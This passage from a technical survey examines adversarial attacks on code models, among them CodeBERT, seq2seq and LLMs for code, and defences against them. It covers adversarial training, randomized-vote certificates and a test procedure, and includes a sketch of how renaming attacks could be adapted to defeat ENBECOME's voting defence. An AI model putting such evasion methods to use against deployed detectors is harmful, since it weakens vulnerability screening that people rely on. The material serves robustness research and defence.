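| Ramakrishnan and colleagues | programs | one edit, filled by gradient | 40% of the loss | every epoch or every second epoch |
| Jia and colleagues | programs | one edit, filled by gradient | one clean pass for each attacked pass | after each clean epoch |

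SPACE starts its attacks with the first batch of fine-tuning. A developer could instead train normally for a few epochs first, but neither SPACE nor Ramakrishnan's group tests a delayed start.

### SPACE's accuracy on ordinary code

Li and colleagues tested SPACE in 2022 on defect detection, code search and code question answering. They mainly compared it with ordinary embedding training, which perturbs every token. They also ran three controls on defect detection. One trained on real programs with random behaviour-preserving edits, and the other two replaced the gradient steps with random noise, one on all tokens and the other only on names. All three averaged the gradient over as many examples per update as SPACE.

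| Training | CodeBERT accuracy (%) | GraphCodeBERT accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.08 | 64.06 |
| Random edits to real programs | 63.25 | 63.47 |
| Random noise on all tokens | 64.02 | 64.41 |
| Random noise on names | 64.57 | 65.08 |
| Gradient steps on all tokens | 64.85 | 64.45 |
| SPACE (gradient steps on names) | 66.01 | 66.12 |

SPACE improves accuracy by 3.93 percentage points on CodeBERT and 2.06 on GraphCodeBERT (the paper's text gives 1.96 for the second). Random noise on names alone improves it by 2.49 and 1.02 points, so searching for harmful directions adds only 1.44 and 1.04. On GraphCodeBERT, gradient steps on all tokens do no better than random noise on all tokens, since the difference of 0.04 points amounts to one function out of 2,700.

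These differences are small for a test set of this size. Each score has a sampling error of about 0.9 points, although testing both models on the same functions makes the comparison more precise than that error implies. Li and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, with the same random seed, because they had limited computing resources, so we don't know how much the scores would change with another seed.

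The code search results are more consistent. The first two columns below give the mean reciprocal rank as a percentage, averaged over six programming languages. For the edited code, Li and colleagues applied the three edits that did the most damage in experiments by Ramakrishnan's group. The last column uses a separate Python test set from CodeXGLUE, in which every function argument has a name like `arg_0`. Its scores are on a different scale from those in the other columns.

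| Training | Original code | Edited code | Python with `arg_0` names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, ordinary | 69.3 | 63.8 | 27.2 |
| CodeBERT, all tokens | 69.5 | 64.7 | 28.3 |
| CodeBERT, SPACE | 70.2 | 68.3 | 32.6 |
| GraphCodeBERT, ordinary | 71.3 | 64.7 | 35.2 |
| GraphCodeBERT, all tokens | 71.5 | 67.1 | 37.8 |
| GraphCodeBERT, SPACE | 72.4 | 70.3 | 41.3 |

SPACE did better than ordinary fine-tuning on original code in all twelve combinations of model and language, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, which is unlikely to be luck even with one seed. The gains on edited code were larger, 4.5 points for CodeBERT and 5.6 for GraphCodeBERT. But every model was tested on the same edited code, so the test measures resistance to typical edits, not to the worst edits for each model.

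It isn't clear which three edits the test set contains. The most damaging edits in the table from Ramakrishnan's group all insert code, but Li and colleagues mention renaming as one of their three. If the other two include an insertion, training on names also helped against edits that no embedding perturbation of fixed size can represent.

For question answering, the score is BLEU:

| Model and data | Ordinary | All tokens | SPACE |
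|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, Python | 34.86 | 36.15 | 36.47 |
| CodeBERT, Java | 32.40 | 33.03 | 33.49 |
| GraphCodeBERT, Python | 35.95 | 36.57 | 37.03 |
| GraphCodeBERT, Java | 33.22 | 33.84 | 34.11 |
| GraphCodeBERT, edited Python | 32.40 | 33.32 | 34.91 |
| GraphCodeBERT, edited Java | 30.12 | 31.21 | 32.86 |

Here, perturbing all tokens gives between 57% and 80% of SPACE's improvement on original code, so leaving the keywords unperturbed matters less than it did for defects. On edited code, perturbing all tokens gives only about 40% of SPACE's improvement.

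### SPACE under attack

Li and colleagues used MHM and ALERT only on defect detection, and only against GraphCodeBERT. Greedy ALERT is the version without the genetic algorithm. The last column shows the robust accuracy implied by the ALERT results.

| Training | MHM success (%) | Greedy ALERT success (%) | ALERT success (%) | Robust accuracy under ALERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.17 | 71.89 | 76.95 | 14.8 |
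| Random edits to real programs | 56.24 | 69.91 | 75.91 | 15.3 |
| Random noise on all tokens | 54.89 | 70.69 | 74.75 | 16.3 |
| Gradient steps on all tokens | 52.36 | 69.34 | 73.53 | 17.1 |
| Random noise on names | 50.27 | 65.81 | 69.54 | 19.8 |
| SPACE | 44.32 | 61.01 | 65.89 | 22.6 |

For ordinary fine-tuning and SPACE, the calculation is

$$64.06\% \times (1-0.7695) = 14.8\%, \qquad 66.12\% \times (1-0.6589) = 22.6\%$$

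If the attack covered all 2,700 test functions, about 399 correct predictions survived it with ordinary fine-tuning and about 609 with SPACE. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the attack succeeding less often. SPACE's higher starting accuracy accounts for less than one percentage point.

SPACE raises robust accuracy by about half, but the trained model is still far from dependable. ALERT fools it on about two thirds of the functions it first got right. A detector that always answered "not vulnerable" would be useless, yet its robust accuracy would be about 53%, because renaming can't change its answer.

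The unequal total budgets described earlier may also favour SPACE over ordinary embedding training. The random controls have the same problem if the noise on names was larger in total than the noise on all tokens.

These controls also bear on the puzzle about the size of SPACE's perturbations. Random noise of the size that the printed settings imply should have almost no effect, yet noise on names lowered ALERT's success by 7.41 points, two thirds of SPACE's improvement. Averaging several passes per update can't fully explain this, because noise on all tokens used the same number of passes and lowered success by only 2.20 points. Either the noise was much larger than the printed settings suggest, or success rates vary a lot between runs.

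Rerunning every experiment in the table with several seeds would help separate these explanations. So would a control with three passes per update and no perturbation, which would show how much of the gain comes from averaging.

### Training on real edits

Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained models on real programs against an adversary much weaker than the one they defined. It makes only one edit to each program, although the tests allow five. The training loop also keeps the same words in each hole for one epoch with seq2seq and two with code2seq, even as the model's weights change.

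To save more time, the loop picks one kind of edit for the whole batch. Suppose inserting a print statement gives two programs losses of 1.0 and 0.2, while renaming a parameter gives them 0.3 and 0.8. The loop picks the print statement for both, with an average loss of 0.6. Choosing separately for each program would give an average of 0.9.

The table shows F1 for predicting method names, averaged over two Java and two Python datasets. Augmentation adds one randomly edited copy of each program.

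| Model | Training | No attack | One edit | Five edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq | ordinary | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.1 |
| seq2seq | augmentation | 33.7 | 23.5 | 18.2 |
| seq2seq | random filling | 39.1 | 30.2 | 25.1 |
| seq2seq | gradient filling | 39.1 | 33.5 | 29.7 |
| code2seq | ordinary | 39.4 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| code2seq | augmentation | 39.6 | 22.1 | 15.0 |
| code2seq | random filling | 40.0 | 25.2 | 19.9 |
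| code2seq | gradient filling | 40.4 | 28.1 | 23.8 |

Training against one-edit attacks also helps against five-edit attacks. The five-edit attack lowers seq2seq's F1 by 64% after ordinary training, but by only 24% after gradient-based training. For code2seq, the drop shrinks from 61% to 41%. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that code2seq benefits less because it reads sampled paths through the syntax tree, and a single edit can change many of them.

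The five-edit attack sampled so few sequences that the true worst case is probably lower in every row. The attack also used the same eight kinds of edit as the training, so these results support training on short sequences to resist longer ones, but they don't show that the model would resist a kind of edit that wasn't in its training. The experiment also didn't include a model trained on five edits, which might have done even better.

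Training with a stronger search seems to protect the model more. Srikant and colleagues trained seq2seq on Python code with their alternating, smoothed search and compared the result with training that used the search from Ramakrishnan's group. Each number is the attack's success rate, in percent, when it may change one site.

| Search used in training | Attack by Ramakrishnan's method | Alternating attack | Alternating, smoothed attack |
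|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19.87 | 23.16 | 30.25 |
| Ramakrishnan's method | 17.99 | 18.87 | 19.11 |
| alternating, smoothed | 12.73 | 13.01 | 13.75 |

Training with the weaker search lowers the success of the strongest attack by 11 points, but lowers the weaker search's own success by less than 2. After either kind of training, the three attacks do about equally well. Perhaps training smooths the loss surface, so that a careful search has less of an advantage over a simple one.

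Srikant and colleagues give no clean accuracy for the trained models, so the most resistant model may also be less accurate on ordinary code.

### Contrastive training and attacks at intervals

The methods so far need a label for every program. Jia and colleagues add an earlier stage that needs none. In contrastive pre-training, a model learns to give two versions of the same program similar vectors and different programs dissimilar ones. In simplified form, the loss for a program is

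$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_1,z_2)/t)}{\sum_{k\neq 1} \exp(\text{sim}(z_1,z_k)/t)}$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the vectors of the two versions, the sum covers $z_2$ and the other programs in the batch, "sim" is cosine similarity, and $t$ is a constant.

Suppose there is one other program, with a similarity of 0.1 to the first version, and $t=0.5$. If the two versions have a similarity of 0.9, the loss is 0.18. If an attacker finds a variable name that lowers their similarity to 0.3, the loss rises to 0.51. An earlier method, ContraCode, makes the second version with random edits. CLAWSAT's pre-training adds a third version, with new names chosen by a gradient search for the highest loss.

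After pre-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on a labelled task. CLAWSAT alternates between an ordinary pass over the data and a pass in which it attacks each batch and trains on the attacked version. The table gives F1 without an attack, then F1 under an attack on one site. Both are means over five trials, with standard deviations of at most 0.35.

| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Python summaries | Java summaries | Python completion | Java clones |
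|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | ordinary | 33.3 / 26.2 | 38.4 / 29.9 | 56.7 / 53.9 | 67.2 / 64.4 |
| none | attack every batch | 33.0 / 32.2 | 37.8 / 34.9 | 55.4 / 55.3 | 66.1 / 65.8 |
| ContraCode | ordinary | 36.3 / 29.0 | 41.4 / 33.0 | 57.7 / 54.8 | 69.3 / 68.9 |
| ContraCode | alternating passes | 41.0 / 39.8 | 41.3 / 38.1 | 58.0 / 57.0 | 69.5 / 69.1 |
| adversarial | ordinary | 36.6 / 30.0 | 41.2 / 33.5 | 57.7 / 54.8 | 69.6 / 69.0 |
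| adversarial | attack every batch | 33.0 / 32.7 | 38.9 / 36.1 | 57.4 / 57.1 | 69.4 / 69.0 |
| adversarial | alternating passes (CLAWSAT) | 42.1 / 40.7 | 41.8 / 38.8 | 58.8 / 57.2 | 69.7 / 69.3 |

Most of the robustness comes from the alternating passes. On Python summaries, adding them to ContraCode raises F1 under attack by 10.8 points, and switching to adversarial pre-training adds only another 0.9. Adversarial pre-training helps more when the encoder stays frozen during fine-tuning, raising F1 under attack from 15.5 to 19.1. Full fine-tuning seems to overwrite most of that benefit.

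Jia and colleagues credit the timing of the attacks, and found that attacking about once per epoch worked better than attacking every batch or waiting several epochs. But their schedule runs one attacked pass for every clean pass, so the model also gets twice as many weight updates per epoch as in ordinary training. It trains on every program in its original form too, whereas the adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues proposed uses only attacked examples. A fairer test of timing would keep the number of updates and the share of clean data the same.

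The large gains on Python summaries may also depend on the use of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. With a transformer, CLAWSAT's F1 was 35.5 under attack and 36.4 without an attack, compared with 32.9 and 34.9 for ContraCode.

The choice of edits used in fine-tuning also affects robustness. Fine-tuning only on edits that replace existing tokens gave an F1 under attack of about 40 on Python summaries, nearly the same as with all edits, while fine-tuning only on insertions gave about 35. As in the experiments of Ramakrishnan's group, training on one change also protected against several. An attack on five sites lowered CLAWSAT's F1 only from 40.7 to 38.1.

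### Fine-tuning on perturbed data without a search

It takes less computation to add random changes to the training data once, before training. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) tried this with five language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, one of them at two levels of numerical precision. They changed only the English instructions, not the code. Their nine kinds of change include typing errors, synonyms, changes of tense, and translation into another language and back.

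The training data had 30,087 instruction-answer pairs. For the evaluation, each model wrote Python functions for 161 problems from the HumanEval benchmark. The score is pass@1, the percentage of problems for which the model's first answer passes the tests, averaged here over the six model versions.

| Model | Original instructions | Perturbed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.1 | 6.2 |
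| Fine-tuned on original data | 30.9 | 26.3 |
| Fine-tuned on perturbed data | 29.9 | 26.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning provides almost all of the improvement on perturbed instructions. Perturbing the training data raises that score by another half a percentage point, which is less than one problem out of 161, and lowers the score on the original instructions by one point. Two of the six versions, StarCoder-1B and DeepSeek-Coder, did worse on perturbed instructions after training on perturbed data.

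Liu and colleagues put more weight on relative degradation, the share of its score that a model loses when the instructions change. Its mean falls from 12.8% to 8.2%. But the measure also improves when the score on the original instructions drops. The averages in the table give a fall in degradation from 14.9% to 10.4%, but it would have fallen only to 13.3% if the score on the original instructions had stayed at 30.9. About two thirds of the apparent gain in robustness therefore comes from the lower score on the original instructions.

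They also varied the share of training examples that were perturbed, and recommend 50% to 70%. Doubling the amount of data helped most models, but tripling it usually didn't help further.

This method needs no inner maximization, so it is easy to apply to a model of any size. But both the training and the test use random changes, so the results don't measure how the models would do if someone searched for the most harmful instruction or variable name.

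### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Worst-case training can be expected to make a model less accurate on ordinary code. If an adversary may rename every variable, a model that is right under every renaming can't rely on variable names. A perfect defect detector would lose nothing by ignoring them, because renaming never creates or removes a defect. But a model that analyses code poorly may use names as hints, and it will do worse if training stops it from using them. Accuracy could fall further when the task is predicting method names, since programmers often choose the names of a method and its variables together.

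Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, try to avoid this drawback by giving the model only the parts of a program that matter for each prediction. They infer types in languages where programmers don't declare them. In their example, the return type of `parseInt` doesn't depend on its arguments, so the model can ignore them when predicting that type. But to predict the type of the second argument, it needs to see that argument. Using the same reduced program for both predictions would lower either robustness or accuracy. They therefore train several models in turn, each with its own reduced version of the program. A model may abstain when it is uncertain, and later models can use the types that earlier ones predicted.

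Li and colleagues cite this work as an example of improving robustness while reducing accuracy, and present SPACE as a way to improve both. The abstract of *Adversarial Robustness for Code* reports 88% accuracy, but measuring the loss requires the same model's accuracy without adversarial training. Abstaining also complicates the comparison, because a model can raise its accuracy by declining hard cases.

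In the experiments above, the effect on clean accuracy seems to depend on how much clean data remains in training. Attacking every batch lowered clean F1 in all eight comparisons in the CLAWSAT table, by 0.2 to 3.6 points. Alternating clean and attacked passes raised it in seven of the eight. Gradient-based training by Ramakrishnan's group, with 40% of the loss on clean programs, also raised clean F1 in seven of eight cases and lowered it by 0.1 in the other. SPACE, with a third of its passes on clean code, improved every clean score that Li and colleagues report. These methods differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. A direct test would vary $\lambda$ alone and report accuracy with and without an attack.

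The gains in clean accuracy also don't depend much on finding the worst case. For seq2seq, random and gradient filling raise clean F1 by the same 5.8 points on average, although gradient filling protects better against attacks. On defect detection with CodeBERT, random noise on names gives nearly two thirds of SPACE's accuracy gain. A developer who mainly wants a more accurate model could therefore try random changes first, without searching for the worst case.

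## Testing whether the trained model is robust

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbations that the training search found. An attacker can search again after training, with other methods and more time, so a test of the trained model should too.

### A test procedure

Start with the final weights and a test set that played no part in training or in choosing the settings.

1. Measure accuracy on the unchanged programs.
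2. Attack the trained model afresh, starting from the original programs.
3. Use several attacks, including some unlike the training adversary. For a model trained on embedding perturbations, these should include renaming by gradient, renaming without gradients, and edits to the program's structure.
4. Give each attack more steps, restarts and candidate names until its success rate levels off.
5. Check that each successful adversarial program still parses, compiles and, where possible, behaves as before.
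6. Count a program as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.
7. Repeat the training and the attacks with several random seeds.
8. Report clean accuracy, robust accuracy, and the attack success rate with its denominator, each with its spread over seeds.

Testing a retrained model only on old adversarial examples can make it seem robust when it is not, as the toy model shows. With weights $(2,\ -1)$, the worst point within a distance of 1 from the embedding $(1,\ 0.5)$ was $(0.11,\ 0.95)$. Suppose retraining changes the weights to $(1,\ 2)$. The model now classifies the old adversarial point correctly, with a loss of only 0.13. But a new search finds the point $(0.55,\ -0.39)$, also at a distance of 1 from the embedding, where the loss is 0.82 and the prediction is wrong.

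If a gradient-free attack succeeds more often in step 4 than a gradient attack allowed the same changes, the training may only have made the gradient misleading.

Step 6 is needed because separate success rates don't determine how often the model withstands every attack. If two attacks each fool the model on 40% of programs, the model withstands both on 60% of programs when the attacks succeed on the same ones, but on only 20% when they succeed on different ones.

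*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) provides an example of step 5. Its attack, STRIKE, first has a language model insert harmless statements, rewrite loops and conditions, and reorder independent statements. It then renames identifiers one at a time, keeping the renaming that most lowers the target model's score. On vulnerability detection, Duan, Lin and colleagues compiled and ran the original and altered programs, and could compare about 88% of the pairs. In 98.4% to 98.8% of those pairs, the altered program kept the original result, such as the same kind of crash. Excluding programs whose result changed lowered the attack's success rate by only 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, but an attack with less careful edits might need a much larger correction.

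STRIKE also shows why a test should cover both names and structure. On CodeBERT, its average success rate over three tasks fell from 76.95% to 63.04% without the structural edits and to 28.89% without the renaming.

### Small perturbations and real names

A model can resist every embedding perturbation it was trained on and still fail when someone renames a variable. With the weights $(2,\ 0.2)$, the toy model's highest loss within a distance of 1 from `width` is 0.65. This is below the threshold of 0.69, so no perturbation in that ball changes the prediction. But `mp3`, a name that a programmer could type, lies at a distance of 1.5, where the loss is 0.75 and the prediction is wrong. The gap between the perturbations covered in training and real renames may be very large for SPACE, whose printed settings move each name by at most 0.001.

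When a renaming attack succeeds, a developer can find out which part of the training failed. The first step is to compare the embedding matrices from before and after the renaming. If their shapes differ, or if any name moved further than its budget, the renaming was outside the perturbation set, and a larger budget or training on real programs might help.

If the renaming lay inside the set, the next step is to run the embedding attack on the same program. If the attack finds a loss at least as high as the renaming did, the search works and the model's robustness on the training programs didn't carry over to this one. If it finds only lower losses, the search is too weak, and training probably missed similar perturbations.

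### Uneven transfer between attacks

Training against one attack often protects a model against similar attacks more than against different ones. Duan and colleagues tested this by splitting each test set in two. They attacked the first half and added the resulting programs to the training data. They then attacked the second half and kept the successful adversarial programs as a fixed test set.

The table gives vulnerability detection accuracy on these fixed sets, averaged over three runs. ALERT changes only names, while CODA and STRIKE also change structure. Unlike STRIKE, CODA takes its edits from programs with the opposite label.

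| Model | Fine-tuned on examples from | STRIKE's set (%) | CODA's set (%) | ALERT's set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | STRIKE | 72.08 | 62.84 | 68.93 |
| CodeGPT | CODA | 62.17 | 58.90 | 67.73 |
| CodeGPT | ALERT | 58.50 | 52.98 | 58.08 |
| CodeT5 | STRIKE | 68.83 | 60.68 | 65.70 |
| CodeT5 | CODA | 45.82 | 53.31 | 48.12 |
| CodeT5 | ALERT | 46.62 | 40.81 | 58.85 |

After fine-tuning on ALERT's examples, CodeT5 gets 58.85% of ALERT's set right but only 40.81% of CODA's. Fine-tuning on STRIKE's examples gives the best result in every column, perhaps because they contain more kinds of edits.

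CodeT5 follows a similar pattern on clone detection. After fine-tuning on examples from ITGen, another renaming attack, it scored 93.41% on ITGen's own set and 95.74% on the set from BeamAttack, which also only renames, but 79.22% on STRIKE's set and 70.79% on CODA's. CodeGPT, fine-tuned in the same way, scored between 70% and 73% on all four sets, so the pattern depends on the model too.

Duan and colleagues point out that these scores measure performance on fixed sets of successful attacks, not on the whole test distribution. The scores are therefore not robust accuracy. Presumably the attacks targeted the models before fine-tuning, so the original model would score zero on each set. Any change to the weights could then raise the score, even if it didn't make the model harder to attack. Several scores in the table are below the 50% that random guessing would give on a task with two labels.

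A useful control would be to fine-tune the model again on clean data with a new seed and test it on the same sets. Running a new attack on each fine-tuned model would be even more informative, because the fixed sets don't measure how far fine-tuning would lower STRIKE's success rate, which averaged 98.54% against the original vulnerability detectors.

It is also uncertain which vulnerability dataset Duan and colleagues used. They describe it as Juliet, a suite of artificial test programs, but the 21,854 training and 2,732 test functions they list match the usual split of Devign, and accuracies of about 64% also fit Devign. If the functions came from Devign, it is unclear how the checks on compiled Juliet programs relate to these results.

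Training a model on several kinds of edit may not protect it against all of them. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) found that fine-tuning made a detector more resistant to some kinds of change but less resistant to identifier substitution, even though the training examples included such substitutions.

### A retest of SPACE and RoPGen

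In March 2026, Han and colleagues published a retest of SPACE and RoPGen on CodeBERT. RoPGen, originally a defence for models that identify a program's author, trains on programs rewritten in other coding styles. The retest is independent of SPACE's developers, but Han and colleagues were also promoting their own defence, ENBECOME.

ENBECOME makes 100 copies of each input, edits the characters of 90% of the names in each copy, runs the model on all the copies, and returns the most common prediction. It does not change the model's weights. The edits insert, replace or delete characters, so `env` might become `enQv`, `enQ` or `nv`, and every occurrence of a name changes in the same way.

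The last four columns give attack success rates in percent.

| Task | Defence | Accuracy (%) | MHM | ALERT | CODA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | none | 61.86 | 36.12 | 46.80 | 44.39 | 42.43 |
| Defect detection | SPACE | 64.23 | 23.40 | 29.85 | 28.64 | 27.29 |
| Defect detection | RoPGen | 63.40 | 20.50 | 21.47 | 23.34 | 21.77 |
| Defect detection | ENBECOME | 62.15 | 8.80 | 8.74 | 11.70 | 9.74 |
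| Clone detection | none | 96.72 | 8.71 | 17.73 | 38.10 | 21.51 |
| Clone detection | SPACE | 97.05 | 5.76 | 10.64 | 21.03 | 12.47 |
| Clone detection | RoPGen | 97.30 | 2.19 | 3.92 | 10.51 | 5.54 |
| Clone detection | ENBECOME | 96.72 | 0.95 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 1.33 |

The paper gives RoPGen's average on clone detection as 3.52%, but RoPGen's three entries average 5.54%, so the table here uses 5.54%. This correction doesn't change the ranking of the defences. The abstract also reports a 0.29% drop in accuracy for ENBECOME on defect detection, but the table shows a rise of 0.29 percentage points.

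In the retest, SPACE raised accuracy on both tasks and lowered the success rate of all three attacks, including CODA, which makes structural edits that SPACE does not train on. On defect detection, it lowered ALERT's success rate by 36%, compared with 14% in the GraphCodeBERT experiment by SPACE's developers. But RoPGen, which trains on real rewritten programs, resisted every attack better than SPACE on both tasks. SPACE was more accurate than RoPGen only on defect detection, by 0.83 points. The comparison does not report how results vary across training seeds, so differences this small may not be reliable.

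All the defences look weaker when measured by robust accuracy. If the success rates count only functions that the model first classified correctly, robust accuracy on defects under ALERT is 32.9% without a defence, 45.1% with SPACE, 49.8% with RoPGen and 56.7% with ENBECOME. Even ENBECOME's result is only slightly above the roughly 53% accuracy of always answering "not vulnerable".

CodeBERT was also the easiest of the five models for ENBECOME to defend. On GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5, StarCoder and CodeLlama, ALERT succeeded between 69% and 87% of the time without the defence and between 13% and 30% with it.

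### Whether the attacks faced the vote

The low attack success rates against ENBECOME are much stronger evidence of robustness if the attacks were designed to fool the vote rather than CodeBERT alone. Han and colleagues never say that they reran the attacks against the vote. They describe adversarial examples as carefully made and easily destroyed by small edits, and they show that most edited copies of an adversarial example get the right label. This suggests that they made the examples for the undefended model and then passed them to ENBECOME.

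Such a test does not follow the second step of the procedure above. An attack on CodeBERT alone can stop as soon as it finds a name that works with one exact spelling, but an attacker who knows about the vote would look for names that still work with a few characters changed.

Adapting the attacks would be straightforward. MHM and ALERT need a score for each candidate program, and the attacker could use the share of copies that get the correct label. The attacker could estimate this share from 10 or 20 copies during the search and use all 100 for the final check. Long names that repeat a harmful token might work well, because a few edits would probably leave at least one repetition intact. An attacker with access to the weights could also average the gradient over several copies before choosing a name.

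The vote could still protect the model, since an attacker would have to fool it on most copies instead of one. Until someone tries such an attack, 9.74% is best read as the success rate of an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Testing with more copies doesn't show how well the vote would work against an attacker who does know about it. The average success rate with 1,000 copies was 10.10%, so the vote had already settled at 100.

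### How the certificate works

Han and colleagues also claim a guarantee. For each program, ENBECOME computes a certified radius, which is the number of identifiers an attacker can rename without changing the majority vote.

The argument adapts a proof for images by Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. They classify many copies of an image, each showing only a few randomly chosen pixels, with the rest replaced by a "no information" symbol. If an attacker has changed only a few pixels, most copies don't show any of them. Those copies are identical to copies of the original image, so the model's votes on them can't change.

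For code, suppose that a program has $h$ identifiers, that each copy retains $k$ of them and hides the rest, and that an attacker renames $r$. The probability that a copy shows at least one renamed identifier is

$$\beta = 1-\frac{\binom{h-r}{k}}{\binom{h}{k}}$$

The fraction $\beta$ is the number of ways to retain $k$ unchanged identifiers divided by the number of ways to retain any $k$ identifiers. When $k=1$, $\beta=r/h$.

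Next, one needs the share of votes for the correct label over all possible copies. The model sees only a random sample of copies, so the method uses a lower bound that holds with probability $1-\alpha$. If all $N$ sampled copies vote for the correct label, the bound is $\alpha^{1/N}$. With 100 copies and $\alpha=0.001$,

$$0.001^{1/100} = 0.933$$

A true share below 0.933 would produce 100 unanimous votes less than once in a thousand trials.

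Take a program with seven identifiers. Perturbing 90% of them, rounded to a whole number, means changing six and retaining one. In the worst case, every copy that shows a renamed identifier switches to the wrong label:

| Identifiers renamed | Share of copies that may switch | Share left for the correct label | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | at least 0.933 | yes |
| 1 | 0.143 | at least 0.790 | yes |
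| 2 | 0.286 | at least 0.648 | yes |
| 3 | 0.429 | at least 0.505 | yes |
| 4 | 0.571 | at least 0.362 | no |

The correct label keeps its majority after three renamings but may not after four, so the radius is three. If one of the 100 votes went to another label, the lower bound would fall from 0.933 to 0.911 and the radius to two. Using more copies can't raise the radius to four, because four renamed identifiers out of seven would appear in more than half of the copies.

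The certificate applies to the majority vote over all possible copies, which a sample of 100 may not match. If 50.5% of all possible copies still voted for the right label after three renamings, a new sample of 100 would choose the wrong label about 42% of the time. Levine and Feizi address this by having the classifier abstain when the vote is too close.

On defect detection, Han and colleagues report an average radius of 1.63 for programs with an average of 6.55 identifiers, and the radius averages 29% of a program's identifiers. On clone detection, the average radius is 2.39 for programs with an average of 8.20 identifiers, and the average share is 31%. These are averages over programs, so they don't guarantee a radius for any particular program. Another table lists a radius of 1.85 and a share of 22% for CodeBERT on defect detection, with no explanation of the difference.

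The radii may also be one too high. The text describes raising $r$ until the condition fails and then returning that $r$, with a guarantee for fewer than $r$ changes. Following this procedure literally would return four in the example above, although the guarantee covers only three changes.

With 100 copies and at least one retained identifier, the radius can't exceed about 43% of the identifiers. The vote misclassifies 38% of programs, and if those counted as zero, the average could be at most 27%, which is below the reported 29%. Either the average leaves those programs out, or the calculation differs from the description in some way.

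### Where the proof fails

The proof requires hidden identifiers to disappear completely. If an attacker renames `nbits` to `mp3`, a copy that hides that identifier must look the same as it would have before the attack. ENBECOME's edits don't meet this requirement because they might turn `nbits` into `nbitQs` and `mp3` into `mpQ3`, and a model can react differently to the two.

A crude model shows that the guarantee can fail. Suppose the model labels a function as defective unless some name contains four or more digits. Suppose also that a defective function has seven names, none containing a digit, and that each selected name receives one random edit. An edit can add at most one digit, so all 100 copies get the label "defective". ENBECOME then reports a radius of three, meaning that renaming up to three variables should not change the label. But if just one variable is renamed to `v20260314`,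 an edit leaves at least seven of its digits, so every copy gets the label "not defective".

More edits per name would remove more of the original but would not fix the proof, because insertions keep all the old characters and replacements keep the length of the name. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold for the implementation that Han and colleagues describe. The vote may still make attacks harder in practice, but its radius is an estimate that depends on how the model treats edited names.

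The proof has a second error, which would remain even if the names disappeared completely. A copy can switch to the wrong label only if it first had the right label and shows a renamed identifier. Han and colleagues bound the probability that both hold by multiplying their separate probabilities, which is valid only under an extra condition such as independence. That condition can fail because an attacker can choose to rename exactly the identifiers that the model relies on.

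Suppose again that there are seven identifiers and each copy retains one. The model gives the right label when it sees any of five identifiers and the wrong label when it sees either of the other two. With enough copies to estimate the shares almost exactly, the two calculations for two renamings are:

$$\text{Han and colleagues:}\quad \tfrac57-\tfrac27\times\tfrac57=0.51$$

$$\text{Levine and Feizi:}\quad \tfrac57-\tfrac27=0.43$$

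The first formula certifies two renamings, but an attacker who renames two of the five useful identifiers can leave the correct label with only three sevenths of the vote. Levine and Feizi subtract the full $\beta$, so their formula correctly does not certify two renamings. The first formula's error makes almost no difference when the vote is unanimous, so the radius of three in the earlier example would still hold if the names were really hidden.

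The paper also defines $k$ inconsistently, first as the number of identifiers perturbed and later as the number retained. The proof works only if $k$ is the number retained. If $k$ were six, the number perturbed, a single renaming would give $\beta=0.857$ and the radius would be zero. Because the radii in the results are positive, the code probably uses the number retained, or something close to it.

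### A certificate that would hold

Two changes would repair the certificate for renaming. The first replaces each hidden identifier with a reserved placeholder, such as `hidden_1`, numbered by order of first appearance in the program. A copy that hides all the renamed identifiers then has the same text before and after the attack. This also covers new names that split into more tokens, since the placeholder replaces them before the tokenizer runs. The second change is to subtract the full $\beta$.

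*On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (2023) comes close to the first change. Its method, CodeDenoise, replaces whole names with others from a vocabulary to estimate whether a model has misclassified a program. Unlike with fixed placeholders, the possible replacements still depend slightly on the attacker's choice of names, because CodeDenoise excludes names already in the program.

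The model must classify programs with most of their names hidden, which is difficult. Levine and Feizi train their classifier on images with hidden pixels for this reason. On MNIST, showing 45 of the 784 pixels gave an accuracy of about 97% and a median guarantee of eight changed pixels. For prose, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* certified more than half of the texts in the news dataset AGNEWS against changes to any five words, and more than half of those in the film-review dataset SST2 against changes to any two. A code model would probably need similar training, and ENBECOME would then lose the advantage of working with any existing model.

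Even a valid certificate of this kind covers only renaming. It doesn't cover inserted variables, rewritten loops or the other structural edits in CODA and STRIKE, because the original and edited programs still differ when the names are hidden.

A different certificate applies to embedding perturbations. *Position* (2025) describes the standard method, randomized smoothing, which adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number in the input and takes a vote over the noisy copies. With two labels and a lower bound $p$ on the correct label's share, the certified distance is

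$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For 100 unanimous votes, $p=0.933$ and $R=1.5\,\sigma$.

This guarantee covers every perturbation within a distance of $R$, but it would be hard to apply to names. The noise added to a single embedding of 768 numbers typically has a length of about $27.7\,\sigma$, more than 18 times the certified distance. Certifying a change from one name's embedding to another's would therefore require the model to classify programs correctly under noise much longer than the distance between the two embeddings.

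## Counting the cost

The compute needed for worst-case training depends on how many times the network runs for each weight update and how much compute each run takes. Attacks on real programs can take far more, because they run the model on thousands of candidates.

### Passes per update

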